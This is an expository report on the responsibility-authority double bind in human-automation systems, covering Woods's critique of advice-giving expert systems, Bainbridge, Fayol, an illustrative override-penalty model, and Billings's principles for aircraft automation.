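# The Responsibility-Authority Double Bind in Cognitive Systems Engineering

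## What responsibility, authority and a double bind are

A responsibility-authority double bind is a situation in which people are responsible for an outcome, lack the authority to do what they judge necessary, and face blame whichever way they choose. The idea belongs to cognitive systems engineering, which studies and designs people and machines as one system. David Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, named the danger when discussing computer programs that give users ready-made solutions. Charles Billings, who studied aviation safety at NASA, later made matching responsibility with authority a foundation of his philosophy of aircraft automation.

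Suppose a hospital physician consults a diagnostic program about a patient with a fever. She enters the findings it prompts her for, and it displays a diagnosis and a treatment. She can ask for a justification, but then she must either accept the diagnosis or override it. If the patient comes to harm, the hospital, the family and perhaps a court will want her to explain her choice. This example is modeled on a hypothetical consultation in Woods's paper. He left readers to judge how typical it was of the "expert systems" of the time, though he noted that developers had built some on that pattern.

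### Responsibility and authority

The word "responsibility" has three meanings in this case. The physician has a duty to examine the patient and choose a treatment, because her post requires it. She is also answerable, so others may later demand an account of what she did and reward or punish her for it. Finally, she contributes causally to what happens. Her contribution is large if she reached the diagnosis by her own reasoning, and small if she passed on a wrong diagnosis that she could not check.

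Any of these can be present without the others. She can do her whole duty and still have to answer for a death. A programmer whose mistake produced the wrong diagnosis may have contributed more to that death than she did, and nobody may ever ask him about it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) remarks that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble in automated plants, and that people who have collected figures on these errors are reluctant to publish them because they are hard to interpret. The double bind concerns answerability, so from here on "responsibility" alone means answerability, and "causal responsibility" means a person's actual contribution to an outcome.

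Authority can also be formal or effective. Formal authority is the right to decide and act that a rule or role gives someone. Effective authority is the practical ability to decide and act in the situation as it unfolds. The physician has full formal authority, since no rule obliges her to follow the program, and Woods grants that such a user has "in principle the authority to override the machine". To have much effective authority, she needs to know what the diagnosis rests on, so that she can reject it for a reason. She also needs enough practice to notice that it looks wrong, time to work out an alternative before the patient gets worse, and some assurance that the consequences for her of a mistaken override will not be far worse than those of a mistaken acceptance. As she loses these, she keeps the formal right to override but becomes almost unable to use it.

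The reverse also happens. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators could evidently take control whenever they liked, but apparently did not have permission to do so.

### Fayol's principle and its converse

The demand that responsibility and authority go together is older than computers. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who rose to run his company, made it in *Administration industrielle et générale*, published in a journal in 1916 and as a book in 1917. *100 years of Henri Fayol* (Voxted, 2017) reports that the 1949 English edition made him famous abroad. Fayol defined authority as "the right to give orders and the power to exact obedience". This definition combines formal and effective authority, as though anyone with the right would also have the power.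 He did distinguish the official authority of a post from the personal authority that comes from intelligence, experience and moral standing, and he thought a good manager had both.

Fayol held that responsibility is the corollary of authority and arises wherever someone exercises it, according to Reshef's *General and Industrial Management*, a university summary of Fayol's book. *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)*, a page on a personal website, describes responsibility as the sanction, reward or penalty, that goes with the exercise of power. Fayol therefore meant answerability, and he worried about people who command without ever having to answer for it. His example was senior civil servants, who he believed exercised authority without responsibility, and he justified the higher pay of commercial managers on that ground, according to HRM Guide's *Classical organization theory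 modified*.

Fayol's rule is that whoever holds authority over something must answer for it. The engineering principle is the converse, that whoever answers for something must hold authority over it. Neither rule implies the other. Fayol's civil servant has authority but answers for nothing, so he breaks Fayol's rule but not the engineers'. The physician satisfies Fayol's rule because she answers for every decision she makes, but she lacks the effective authority that the engineers' rule requires.

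Management textbooks merged the two rules into a principle of parity. Iino (飯野), in *バーナード対アーウィック* ("Barnard versus Urwick"), reports that nearly all organization and management textbooks taught this principle, under names such as parity, equality or correspondence. Chester Barnard, an American executive and organization theorist, called the principle wrong. In his experience, most posts in a formal organization carried more responsibility than authority. Lyndall Urwick and other defenders of the traditional principles replied to him.

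Part of that quarrel is over whether parity describes how organizations are or how they ought to be. Barnard's observation counts heavily against it as a description. If parity is a standard, the observation might only show how many organizations fall short of it. Even then the observation has some force, since anyone who proposes a standard that hardly any post meets needs to argue that organizations could meet it.

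Fayol did notice the subordinate's predicament. In Reshef's summary, Fayol held that departing needlessly from the line of authority is an error, but keeping to it when the business suffers is a greater one. He thought an employee who has to choose and cannot reach his superior should have the courage to do what the general interest requires, provided there are precedents and superiors have set the example. Where they have not, the employee can expect blame for either disobeying or the damage.

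### Bateson's double bind

The phrase "double bind" comes from psychiatry. Bateson, Jackson and colleagues (1956), in *Toward a theory of schizophrenia*, used it for a situation in which a person "can't win" whatever he does. It requires at least two people, one of whom is the victim, and repeated experience rather than a single shock. The victim receives a command backed by a threat of punishment. He then receives a second message, often through posture or tone of voice, that contradicts the command at a more abstract level, for instance that he must not see the punishment as punishment. He can neither leave nor comment on the contradiction.

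In one of their illustrations, a mother who wants her child out of her sight tells him that he is tired and needs his sleep. If the child reads her correctly, he has to face the fact that she does not want him, so he learns to misread her to keep the relationship. The researchers hypothesized that a life of such exchanges could produce the ways of communicating that psychiatrists see in schizophrenia, but acknowledged that they had not tested their account of the family statistically.

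In the engineering use, a double bind is still a situation in which a person must choose, cannot leave, and faces a penalty whatever she chooses. This use drops the family, the illness and the requirement that messages contradict each other at different levels, and it does not depend on a theory of schizophrenia. The physician may have received no contradictory message at all; her trouble comes from how the hospital has distributed responsibility and authority. Some of the older meaning may survive where written policy leaves the choice to her judgement while her colleagues make it plain that nobody overrides the program, but the definition does not require this. Visser, in *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind*, holds that the original meaning grew muted as the concept spread into fields such as organization and policy science. The engineering use fits that description, and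 Woods's reference list has no entry for Bateson.

A double bind is also more than a mismatch, which is any assignment where one party carries out or controls a function and another answers for its result. Organizations have many harmless mismatches. For example, a head of surgery answers for operations that her juniors perform, but if she can watch them, stop them and take over, she has the authority she needs and nobody is in a double bind.

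### Supervisors and joint cognitive systems

Automation created new ways for responsibility and authority to be mismatched by changing what operators do. Woods describes a shift from the perceptual and motor skills of manual control to monitoring, planning and managing faults. In this new job, usually called supervisory control, a computer runs the process from moment to moment, and a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Flach (2017) recounts in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* that Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer whose work shaped the field, thought this intervention was unavoidable because automated control systems would meet situations their designers had not anticipated. People would then have to diagnose the problem and improvise a response.

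Bainbridge described how poorly the job prepares operators for that moment. Manual skills decay without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice when they take over, and the process probably needs unusual handling at that point. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to act at once must rely on minimal information.

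Monitoring does not solve the problem either, because vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention effectively on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and on more dimensions, no one can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task", in a job that is "very boring but very responsible".

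Her paper argues from earlier studies and from plants she knew, mostly in the process industries, and it does not measure authority. It does explain how operators can gradually lose effective authority without any change in the rules. They still have the right to take over and are still responsible for abnormal conditions, but they have lost much of the skill and information they need to use that right.

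Each such job results from a decision about function allocation, that is, about which functions to give to people and which to machines. In the classic method, the "Fitts list", named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, the designer lists what people do better and what machines do better, then assigns each task accordingly. Bainbridge, following other writers, judged this no longer sufficient, because it leaves out how person and computer work together and how the person is to keep up skill and motivation. In practice, she thought, designers often automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Neither procedure settles who will answer for the result. A designer can move a function from a person to a machine, but the machine cannot answer for the result, so whoever is on shift still does unless someone decides otherwise.

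Erik Hollnagel and David Woods objected to treating person and machine as separate components. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a 1983 paper reprinted in 1999, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) contrasted their approach with older studies of man-machine systems, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. In their definition, quoted by Flach, a cognitive system pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. It can view a problem in more than one way, and it works from concepts as well as from incoming data. Hollnagel and Woods wrote that people are obviously cognitive systems, that machines are "potentially if not actually", and that the man-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system". Two years after the original paper, Woods called this whole a joint cognitive system and proposed judging it by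 its combined performance, which should exceed what the person or the machine could achieve alone.

When a physician in the double bind accepts a wrong diagnosis, the failure therefore belongs to the arrangement of physician, program and hospital, and a better arrangement might have caught the error. Answerability is harder to share in this way, because a court can summon the physician or the managers who bought the program, but not a joint cognitive system.

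### One principle, three readings

This report examines the principle that whoever answers for an outcome should have the authority, effective as well as formal, to do what they judge necessary to secure it. Two people can agree with that sentence but take it to mean different things.

Some mean that it is unfair to hold the physician responsible for a result she could not change. No experiment could refute this claim, which would hold even if hospitals that put their physicians in a bind lost fewer patients. It also leaves the remedy open, since the hospital could either give her more authority or move the responsibility to whoever controls the result.

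A separate claim is that joint cognitive systems perform worse when people answer for what they cannot control. This is an empirical claim and not obviously true, and to test it a researcher would want to compare the same work with and without the mismatch. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurized water reactor, need a reliable automatic response. Giving an operator the last word there would presumably make things worse. The effect of blame is also uncertain. It might make people careful, but Fayol wrote that fear of responsibility "paralyses much initiative".

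The sentence can also serve as a rule for design. Designers and managers would go through a system's functions, ask who will answer for each, and check that this person can see what the machine is doing and has the time, skill and means to intervene. The rule can rest on fairness or on performance, and it can be worth following even if it has exceptions. Barnard's objection applies most strongly to this reading, though. If most posts carry more responsibility than authority, designers can only narrow the gap, and they need some way to decide how large a gap is tolerable. The rule is also hard to follow in cases like the reactor, where designers have good reason to withhold authority from the operator. Someone would then have to take the responsibility away as well, and designers do not usually decide who will answer to a court.

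## Woods's argument about machines that give advice

Designers can also withhold authority from a user unintentionally, and Woods described a way of building expert systems that would have this effect. The systems he meant are machine advisers, which offer a diagnosis, solution or plan for a person to accept or reject. He discussed the double bind itself in little more than a paragraph of his 1985 paper, but that paragraph is based on a longer analysis of the job such a system leaves for its user.

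### The job left to the user

Developers who work in this way set out to build a stand-alone expert. They judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct and treat how people will use it as a secondary question. The program still needs someone to supply it with data and carry out its recommendations, and designers typically leave both tasks to the user instead of automating them. The physician with the feverish patient therefore has to gather data for the program and filter out any wrong solutions. Woods remarked that the designers of such a system are working out how to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment.

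The program also controls the consultation, since it determines which findings the physician has to supply. Woods cited human factors research on how this kind of machine control can harm users and overall performance. Developers tended to treat physicians' reluctance to adopt the program's solutions as a separate problem and looked for ways to make the program more attractive. One proposal was to add useful functions such as data-entry forms and standard reports. Another, from Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber in 1983, was to let physicians report the facts they considered important "even if they are not used internally". A physician could then enter the finding she thought decisive without affecting the diagnosis. Woods thought reluctance was very often a symptom of a flaw in how the designers had coupled the person to the program.

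Even the program's output was less clear than the words "accept" and "reject" suggest. These systems usually displayed several possible diagnoses with a confidence value for each, and Woods asked which of them counted as the machine's solution. If the display shows 0.6 for a mild infection and 0.3 for a lethal one that needs treatment within the hour, a physician who simply adopts the more likely diagnosis may be making a terrible decision. The numbers could also mislead her. The methods that produced them usually supported only a ranking, but the display presented them as measurements on an even scale, so she could not safely conclude that the mild infection was twice as likely as the lethal one.

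### Accept or reject

Woods asked whether the physician could really use her right to override when her only practical options were to accept or reject the program's output. He saw a great danger of a double bind and predicted that users would respond in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding or creating grounds for calling it unreliable. Others would leave the decision to the computer and never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too severe for them. A hospital gains nothing from the program if users always reject its output, and it has no protection against the program's mistakes if they never do.

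Woods's comparison with human specialists explains why he blamed the design and not just the program's imperfection. He observed that people who refer a problem to a specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together. The specialist typically becomes the main problem solver and then answers for the result. A program can take over the problem solving in much the same way, but it cannot take responsibility for the result.

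The comparison does not fit every referral. Sometimes a specialist gives an opinion and the patient stays with the physician who asked for it. She may be no better able to check his opinion than a computer's, but she can ask him what he would conclude if a finding were different, or tell him why she doubts him. Woods's hypothetical machine consultant offers at most a justification of its solution.

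Woods doubted that it was a good use of the physician or the program for her to make her own diagnosis first and then compare it with the program's. This apparent solution leaves the double bind in place, and it makes her a duplicate of the machine when a combination of different abilities might be more reliable. It also requires her to stay good at diagnosis while a program does most of the diagnosing. Woods thought that cognitive skills, like manual ones, depend on practice, and he reported commercial reasons for letting them decline. He had seen developers worry that explanations would help competitors build comparable systems, because the explanations consisted of the rules that had led to each solution. Some developers of diagnostic programs also dismissed good explanations because they feared that a user who learned from them could leave and compete with the company.

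Woods took an example from circuit design. Finegold (1984) described an experienced engineer who must either let a layout program do all the work or do it all himself. If he lets the program run, it may finish with five wires unconnected, and his employer expects him to fix them. He can see that the program has failed, but he does not know why it placed the components as it did or why it could not connect the rest, so he has to think through the whole problem from the beginning.

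### The evidence Woods cited

Woods wrote that other researchers had already observed the double bind. He cited the Hoogovens report of 1976, a human factors evaluation of a hot strip mill issued by British Steel and the steelmaker Hoogovens, to show that it occurs when automation increases without addressing the operator's new role as a supervisor. He cited Fitter and Sime's 1980 chapter, "Responsibility and shared decision making", to show that it also occurs with decision aids that offer solutions without using artificial intelligence. Neither work is readily available, so this report relies on Woods's account of both. He did not report how many operators or users were involved, what they did, or how the observers recognized a double bind. His citations suggest that the problem was probably familiar in industry before expert systems arrived, but we cannot tell from them how common or serious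 it was.

Woods cited Perry Miller's *ATTENDING* (1983) for the claim about specialists. Its abstract describes a computer program that critiques an anesthetist's plan, so it is an unexpected source for a claim about how people refer problems to one another. Miller may have discussed referrals in passing. Unless he also studied them, the claim is best taken as an appeal to common experience, though a fairly persuasive one.

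Nine years later, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) still described the results on splitting authority from responsibility as "limited but consistent" in *Behind Human Error*, a book-length review of research on error. They relied mainly on Roth, Bennett and Woods's 1987 study of an expert system and Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant.

### Three ways of being wrong

The 1994 book defined the double bind for practitioners in general, the people doing the work on the scene. They are held responsible for the outcome but "lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary", and in hindsight they can be charged with error whatever they chose. A machine adviser can put practitioners in this bind even if its makers describe its output as only advice, because it controls the problem-solving process and so has the effective authority.

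A rule book can have the same effect. Procedures and machine advice are both brittle when people follow them by rote, meaning they tend to fail abruptly in situations their designers did not anticipate. Woods and colleagues drew on studies of nuclear plant operators who worked from paper instructions in simulated and actual accidents. The operators sometimes kept to the instructions when circumstances called for something else. At other times they saw that the instructions would not work but adapted them badly, for instance by missing a side effect. If managers hold operators accountable for both kinds of error, neither obeying nor improvising protects them.

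In hindsight, a physician with a machine adviser can be wrong in three ways. She can reject the program's diagnosis when it is correct, follow it when it is wrong, or rightly reject it and then fail to find the correct diagnosis herself. Woods's 1985 description of the double bind did not spell out the third possibility, although the example of the engineer with his five wires is close to it. Judging the machine correctly does not protect her, because she also has to solve the problem, possibly late and with little preparation.

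Reviewers make all of these judgments knowing how the case ended, so they are subject to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could be known at the time. Woods and Cook describe the typical experiment in *Perspectives on Human Error*. Two groups read the same account of a case, but researchers give one group a bad ending and the other a neutral one. The group with the bad ending judges the same actions more severely. Caplan, Posner and Cheney found this among anesthesiologists in 1991. Their reviewers consistently rated care as substandard when the patient had come to harm and as up to standard when an identical case had ended neutrally.

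Hindsight bias is a different effect, in which people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely than people who do not. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that this happened even when he told people to ignore what they knew. According to Woods and Cook, people who know the outcome also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they knew themselves. A reviewer with hindsight bias would think that the physician should have seen the program's mistake coming, whereas one with outcome bias might accept that she could not have seen it and still think worse of her decision.

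These experiments did not test people who had followed or overridden a machine, so applying their findings to machine advice is an inference, though a plausible one. If it is right, the double bind depends partly on how reviewers judge decisions. A hospital that judged its physicians only by what they could have known would not penalize a well-reasoned choice that ended badly, so its physicians would face hard decisions but not a double bind. However, outcome bias alone does not explain why physicians would stop overriding the program, since it applies to bad outcomes whether they followed the program or overrode it. That would require reviewers to forgive a physician who agreed with the program more readily than one who departed from it.

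### When overriding is worth the risk

Woods wrote that users may never override the machine if the consequences of a mistaken override are too severe, but he did not calculate the threshold. The following model calculates it for a simplified case. The present author devised the model as an illustration, using invented numbers, and did not take it from Woods or his sources.

Let p be the chance, as the physician sees it, that the program is wrong about this patient. Let F be the penalty she suffers for following wrong advice and O the penalty for overriding correct advice. These are penalties to her, such as a lawsuit or a reprimand, and they need not match the harm to the patient. If she accepts the diagnosis, her expected penalty is pF. If she overrides it, her expected penalty is (1 − p)O. Overriding is the better choice for her when (1 − p)O is less than pF, which works out as

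p > O/(O + F).

With equal penalties the threshold is 0.5, so she should override whenever she thinks the program is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is nine times the penalty for following wrong advice, the threshold rises to 0.9, and overriding makes sense for her only if she is more than 90 percent sure that the program is wrong. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold falls to 0.1, and she should override on a modest suspicion.

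So far the model assumes that whenever the program is wrong, her own diagnosis is right. To drop that assumption, let q be the chance that her own solution also fails, and R the penalty if it does. The expected penalty for overriding becomes (1 − p)O + pqR, and the threshold becomes

p > O/(O + F − qR).

If all three penalties equal 1 and the physician's own solution fails half the time, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Once qR reaches F, overriding never lowers her expected penalty. Even if she were certain that the program was wrong, she would gain nothing by overriding it, because her expected penalty for trying her own solution would be at least as large as the penalty for accepting the program's. This could easily happen. If reviewers punish her own failed attempt twice as hard as a mistake she shared with the program, qR reaches F when half her attempts fail. Bainbridge described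 operators whose skills have decayed through years of monitoring. Such an operator has a high q and can reach this point even if nobody treats overriding as worse than accepting.

In the model, p is given, but the physician has to estimate it for each patient. In a footnote, Woods proposed describing this task with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity from response criterion. Sensitivity here is the physician's ability to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and her response criterion is how much evidence she needs before she accepts or rejects a solution, given the harms and benefits of the possible outcomes. The penalties in the model set her criterion, while her sensitivity determines how much her estimate of p changes when she looks at a particular case.

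Suppose the program is wrong about 10 patients in every 100. The physician has some way of checking its output, perhaps a sense that a diagnosis looks odd for this type of patient. This check leads her to doubt roughly 80 percent of the wrong diagnoses and 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 100 patients, she will on average doubt 8 wrong diagnoses and 4.5 right ones. When she doubts a diagnosis, the chance that it is wrong is 8/12.5, or 0.64. When she doesn't, the chance is about 0.02, and she should accept the diagnosis under any of the penalties considered here.

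| Penalties | Override when p exceeds | Best choice for her when in doubt (p = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, and her own solution always works | 0.5 | Override |
| Overriding correct advice costs nine times as much | 0.9 | Accept |
| Following wrong advice costs nine times as much | 0.1 | Override |
| Equal, but her own solution fails half the time | 0.67 | Accept |

The second row shows how the physician's interest can conflict with the patients'. If her own diagnoses are sound, acting on her doubts would mean 6.5 wrong treatments per 100 patients: the 2 program errors she misses and the 4.5 correct diagnoses she overrides. Accepting every diagnosis from the program would mean 10. Because the penalties make that safer for her, 3.5 more patients in every 100 get the wrong treatment.

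A more accurate check can justify overriding the program despite the ninefold penalty. If she doubted only 0.5 percent of the right diagnoses, a diagnosis she doubted would have a 95 percent chance of being wrong, and she should override it. A more accurate program has the opposite effect. If it were wrong about only 1 patient in 100, a diagnosis she doubted using her original check would have a 14 percent chance of being wrong, and she should accept it even if the penalties were equal. That would be good for patients on the whole, but she would still be held responsible for the 1 in 100 the program got wrong.

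### Does the choice always create a double bind?

In this model, a person who can only accept or reject a machine's advice is not always trapped. A head nurse who gets a staff roster from a computer may have only those two options, but she can see at a glance that it has put someone on two wards at once. If she has time to draw up another roster, she can reject this one for a reason anybody would accept, so she has enough authority over the roster she is responsible for.

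The choice becomes a trap when the penalties are lopsided, when the output is hard to check, or when the person has little chance of solving the problem alone. Woods raised all three difficulties but attributed the refusal to override to the penalty for a mistaken override. In the model, poor checking may be enough by itself. Someone who cannot tell good output from bad has the same p in every case, so her best choice is to accept everything if p is below her threshold and reject everything if it is above. Woods predicted both failures, and in the model they occur even when the penalties are equal. A hospital that promised never to punish a mistaken override might therefore see little change if its physicians still could not check the program's output.

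A sceptic could rightly object that the possibility of error in both directions is not enough to create a double bind. A surgeon deciding whether to operate can be wrong either way without a computer involved, because the decision is uncertain. A machine adviser can add a special penalty for departing from its advice, or a form of consultation that takes away the work through which a physician would have learned enough to judge the case. If it adds neither, and the physician can still order another test or ask a colleague, she has the same authority as before and one more opinion to consider.

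Interviews with hospital staff give some support to both sides. In *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?*, Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 physicians, nurses, managers and computer staff at four Italian hospitals, two of which did not yet use such systems. Clinicians who felt they had little control over the software feared that it would reduce their autonomy or be used against them in a legal dispute. Those who felt more in control complained about technical faults and ease of use, and some regarded the system as just a working tool. People at the same hospital often held different views, which suggests that the software and the hospital's rules do not by themselves determine who feels trapped. However, the interviews recorded only attitudes, and at two of the hospitals these were expectations about a system that nobody there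 had used.

Physicians may remain responsible because they have the right to override. In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, a study of physicians in India and Singapore, most thought they would be legally liable when artificial intelligence advised them on prescriptions, because they made the final decision. Some thought the hospital should share the liability if it made the system mandatory. A senior resident reasoned that if the system did not force a choice, responsibility lay with clinicians because they could follow or override it. This view is sensible if clinicians can judge the advice, but if they cannot, their formal right to override does little except make them answerable.

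In *Potentials and challenges of next generation sequencing-guided individualized treatment*, health workers using a program that recommended tuberculosis treatments felt that they kept full responsibility and full autonomy. They said they examined the recommended regimens critically, especially when a patient deteriorated. The arrangement they described is more comfortable than that of Woods's physician, perhaps partly because they could watch how the patient responded and change the treatment, whereas Woods's physician makes a single decision. Some worried that less experienced physicians would come to depend on the program, and according to the model, those physicians would have the most trouble checking it.

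### Machines that inform or critique

Woods's remedy was for the machine to act as a good consultant, which he saw as a source of information for the person solving the problem, more like a member of her staff than a substitute for her. He and Robert Sorkin had analyzed an automated monitor and a human as two decision makers in series, and concluded that the human does better to treat the monitor's output as evidence than as a solution to accept or reject. A strong bias in the monitor toward or against reporting an event quickly reduces the value of that evidence, even if the monitor is sensitive.

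Woods also drew on studies of how people advise one another. In 1980 Alty and Coombs examined how expert advisers helped university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser kept control, asked for specific facts, thought, and produced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the user's actual problem. In the more successful sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods saw a striking parallel between the unsatisfactory adviser and his hypothetical consultant. The studies did not directly address blame or authority, but they suggest that a person can give advice in much the same unhelpful way as a program.

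Two kinds of system seemed promising to Woods. One displays the problem graphically, so that users can see how their actions would affect it. The other critiques a plan the user has already made. Miller's program was of the second kind. The anesthetist proposed a plan, and the program discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. In *ATTENDING*, Miller contrasted this approach with medical systems that in effect try to tell a physician what to do, and suggested that it might avoid some of their social, medical and medicolegal drawbacks. In a companion paper, *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) reported that the program was being used experimentally to teach anesthesia residents, and called its advantages "potential". Later researchers compared critiquing systems with systems that offer solutions.

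In the model, a critique should help in two ways. The physician has already worked on the problem, so she has her own solution and it is more likely to succeed, which lowers q. The critique also gives her specific reasons to check against the patient, which should raise her sensitivity. She can change one drug and keep the rest of the plan, so she no longer has to choose between the machine's whole answer and her own. A 1984 study by Smith and Goodman, which Woods and colleagues cite, offers some indirect support for giving people reasons as well as instructions. People assembling an electrical circuit made more errors when they had only a list of steps than when they also had an explanation of how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function.

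Woods wrote that designers should start by finding out what goes wrong in the existing work. He did not want every machine to be a critic. If the environment is dangerous, an automated decision system may be the answer, and if people are inconsistent or forget things, duplicating their work may be reasonable. But if people settle on one explanation too early, he suspected that a program offering its own solution could narrow their search further.

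Critiquing may also leave some of the double bind in place. A physician who dismisses a warning for a good reason can still have to justify that decision in court if the patient dies, and outcome bias will make her reason look worse than it did at the time. If the program issues many warnings, she may find it safest to order every test it mentions. She would then defer to the critic much as other physicians defer to a program that gives them a diagnosis. Miller's design makes this less likely by presenting the trade-offs between risks, since a physician who can point to the risk of following a warning has a defense, though the people who review her decision may not accept it.

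## Billings's principle for aircraft automation and the case against it

A program's bad advice harms a patient only if a physician acts on it, but an airliner's automation acts on its own. It steers, sets engine power and, on some aircraft, blocks a pilot's command. Charles Billings therefore had to ask how much a machine may do without a person's consent, and his answer started from responsibility.

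The Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines, had complained that the industry lacked a "scientifically based philosophy of automation" for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. Billings (1991) tried to supply one in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. He was worried about a new class of accident, in which automation had failed, or had worked as designed in circumstances where its design was unsafe. He did not claim that automation had made flying more dangerous. Accident rates had stayed level or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft, and there had been only one fatal accident involving a Boeing 757 or 767.

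### From responsibility to command

Billings assumed that people would remain ultimately responsible for flight safety, and concluded that they must be in command. To command effectively, pilots must be involved, with an active role in either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that fly it for them. To be involved, they must be informed, because without information about the flight, he wrote, any decisions they make "approach randomness".

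One of Billings's examples was the accident of a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific near San Francisco. After an engine failed, the autopilot compensated until it was working at its limits. Several instruments showed this, but the crew did not notice. Billings blamed the accident at least partly on the crew's remoteness from the details of what the machine was doing. Since the crew already had the information in front of them, the case supports his demand for involvement better than his demand for information.

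Billings added four requirements. Pilots must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, and digital computers in particular fail unpredictably. The automation must be predictable, because pilots detect a failure by comparing what the system does with what they expect it to do. If its normal behavior often surprises them, they cannot recognize a fault. The automation should also monitor the pilots, because they make mistakes too. For instance, a navigation computer could question a waypoint at a west longitude entered between two at east longitudes.

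Finally, people and machines must know one another's intentions, or they cannot tell an error from a change of plan. Billings cited a study of incident reports in which handling an in-flight emergency led to a second problem in about a third of cases. He thought clearer communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these second problems.

He also listed attributes that automation should have, and arranged most of them in pairs where more of one may mean less of the other. One pair was accountability and subordination. By accountability he meant that the machine can explain its decisions when the pilot asks, which is much less than answerability. A pilot about to hit another aircraft has no time for an explanation, so Billings wanted the machine to inform the pilot in advance, as the TCAS collision-avoidance system does when it points out nearby traffic before it calls for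 a maneuver. Failing that, he thought pilots should know the machine's rules so well that they need no explanation.

A subordinate machine never takes command except in situations defined in advance, and even then the pilot must be able to overrule it easily. Billings thought some existing equipment could be "insubordinate". Certain electronic engine controllers cut an engine back to idle if they detected it turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running, and the crew could not disable this feature. On a twin-engine aircraft that had already lost one engine, the controller could cut the remaining engine to idle.

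### The wording of the principle and the US rule

Woods and colleagues, in their 1994 review of research on error, quoted Billings's 1991 premise as saying that people who are to remain responsible for safe operation "must retain effective authority". Billings's own statement of the principle was that if pilots and controllers are to keep responsibility for the safe operation or separation of aircraft, they "must retain the authority to command those operations". This wording omits "effective", so purely formal authority would satisfy it. Billings clearly wanted more than that, since pilots need involvement and information to use their authority. The quotation is therefore fair to his position.

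Billings wrote that the US Federal Aviation Regulations give the pilot in command "essentially unlimited authority" to fulfill this responsibility, and he called this axiomatic in civil aviation. The rule, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. But "essentially unlimited" is too strong, because the rule lets the pilot depart from the operating rules only in an emergency that requires immediate action, and only as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must also send a written report of the departure if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

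The rule is also mainly about authority among people. It bars an airline manager or a passenger from taking over the captain's decisions. It does not require a manufacturer to build an aircraft that performs every maneuver the captain commands, and separate regulations govern aircraft design. A pilot can therefore have full authority under 91.3 and still fly an aircraft that does not carry out a command.

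### Logic, fairness or safety

Billings presented his requirements as following from an axiom, but pilots' responsibility for safety does not logically imply that they should have authority. That inference needs a premise connecting the two. The regulation does not supply one, since it only grants responsibility and authority together.

One possible premise is moral. Billings expanded his NASA reports into a book, *Aviation Automation*, which has a chapter on responsibility and authority. Sidney Dekker, his research assistant on the book, later described its argument in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, a magazine article for air traffic controllers. According to Dekker, Billings was troubled by plans for "free flight", in which aircraft would choose their own routes. The planners admitted that controllers could not detect every conflict between such routes and would have to rely on automation.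 Billings objected that controllers would still take the blame, and that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority". The wording is Dekker's, from about two decades later. This is a principle of fairness, and planners could satisfy it by exempting controllers from blame for conflicts that only a computer could have found.

In 1991 Billings relied more on a practical premise. Apart from what the law required, he wrote, automation is fallible, and people have to detect its failures, correct the consequences and keep the flight safe until the automation recovers. Aircraft also fail in ways no designer foresees. He cited a DC-10 whose engine failed catastrophically near Sioux City in 1989, and an Aloha Airlines 737 whose fuselage failed over Hawaii. People can reason by analogy about situations nobody has met before, and he thought computers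 could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains. On this reading, pilots should have authority because somebody has to deal with the unforeseen, and a machine that bypasses them makes them less able to do so.

Billings allowed that a practical premise can be true of one function and false of another, but he placed the burden of proof on designers. They would have to prove "conclusively" that their automation had no inadequacies and would not fail before the aviation community could consider an alternative view. No designer or pilot could meet that standard. A fairer test would compare how often the aircraft comes to harm when the pilot has final authority with how often it does when the automation has it.

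In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) widened the diagnosis, relating the incidents to automation that was complex, autonomous and tightly coupled, and that gave operators too little feedback. His remedy was better communication, coordination and cooperation between people and machines. He seems to have changed his diagnosis more than his principle, since the reasoning in Dekker's summary of the book is almost unchanged. It has a premise (controllers are responsible for separating traffic), an axiom (controllers must remain in command) and six corollaries about involvement, information, monitoring, predictability and intent.

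### Hard and soft limits on the pilot

"Fly-by-wire" aircraft, in which computers translate the pilot's control inputs into movements of the surfaces that steer the aircraft, put the principle to a direct test. Engineers can program these computers to provide "envelope protection", which keeps the aircraft within the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which it can safely fly. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) explains that the Airbus A320 has "hard" limits, which pilots can override only by switching off certain flight control computers. The Boeing 777 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 have "soft" limits, which pilots can override, typically by using more force on the controls.

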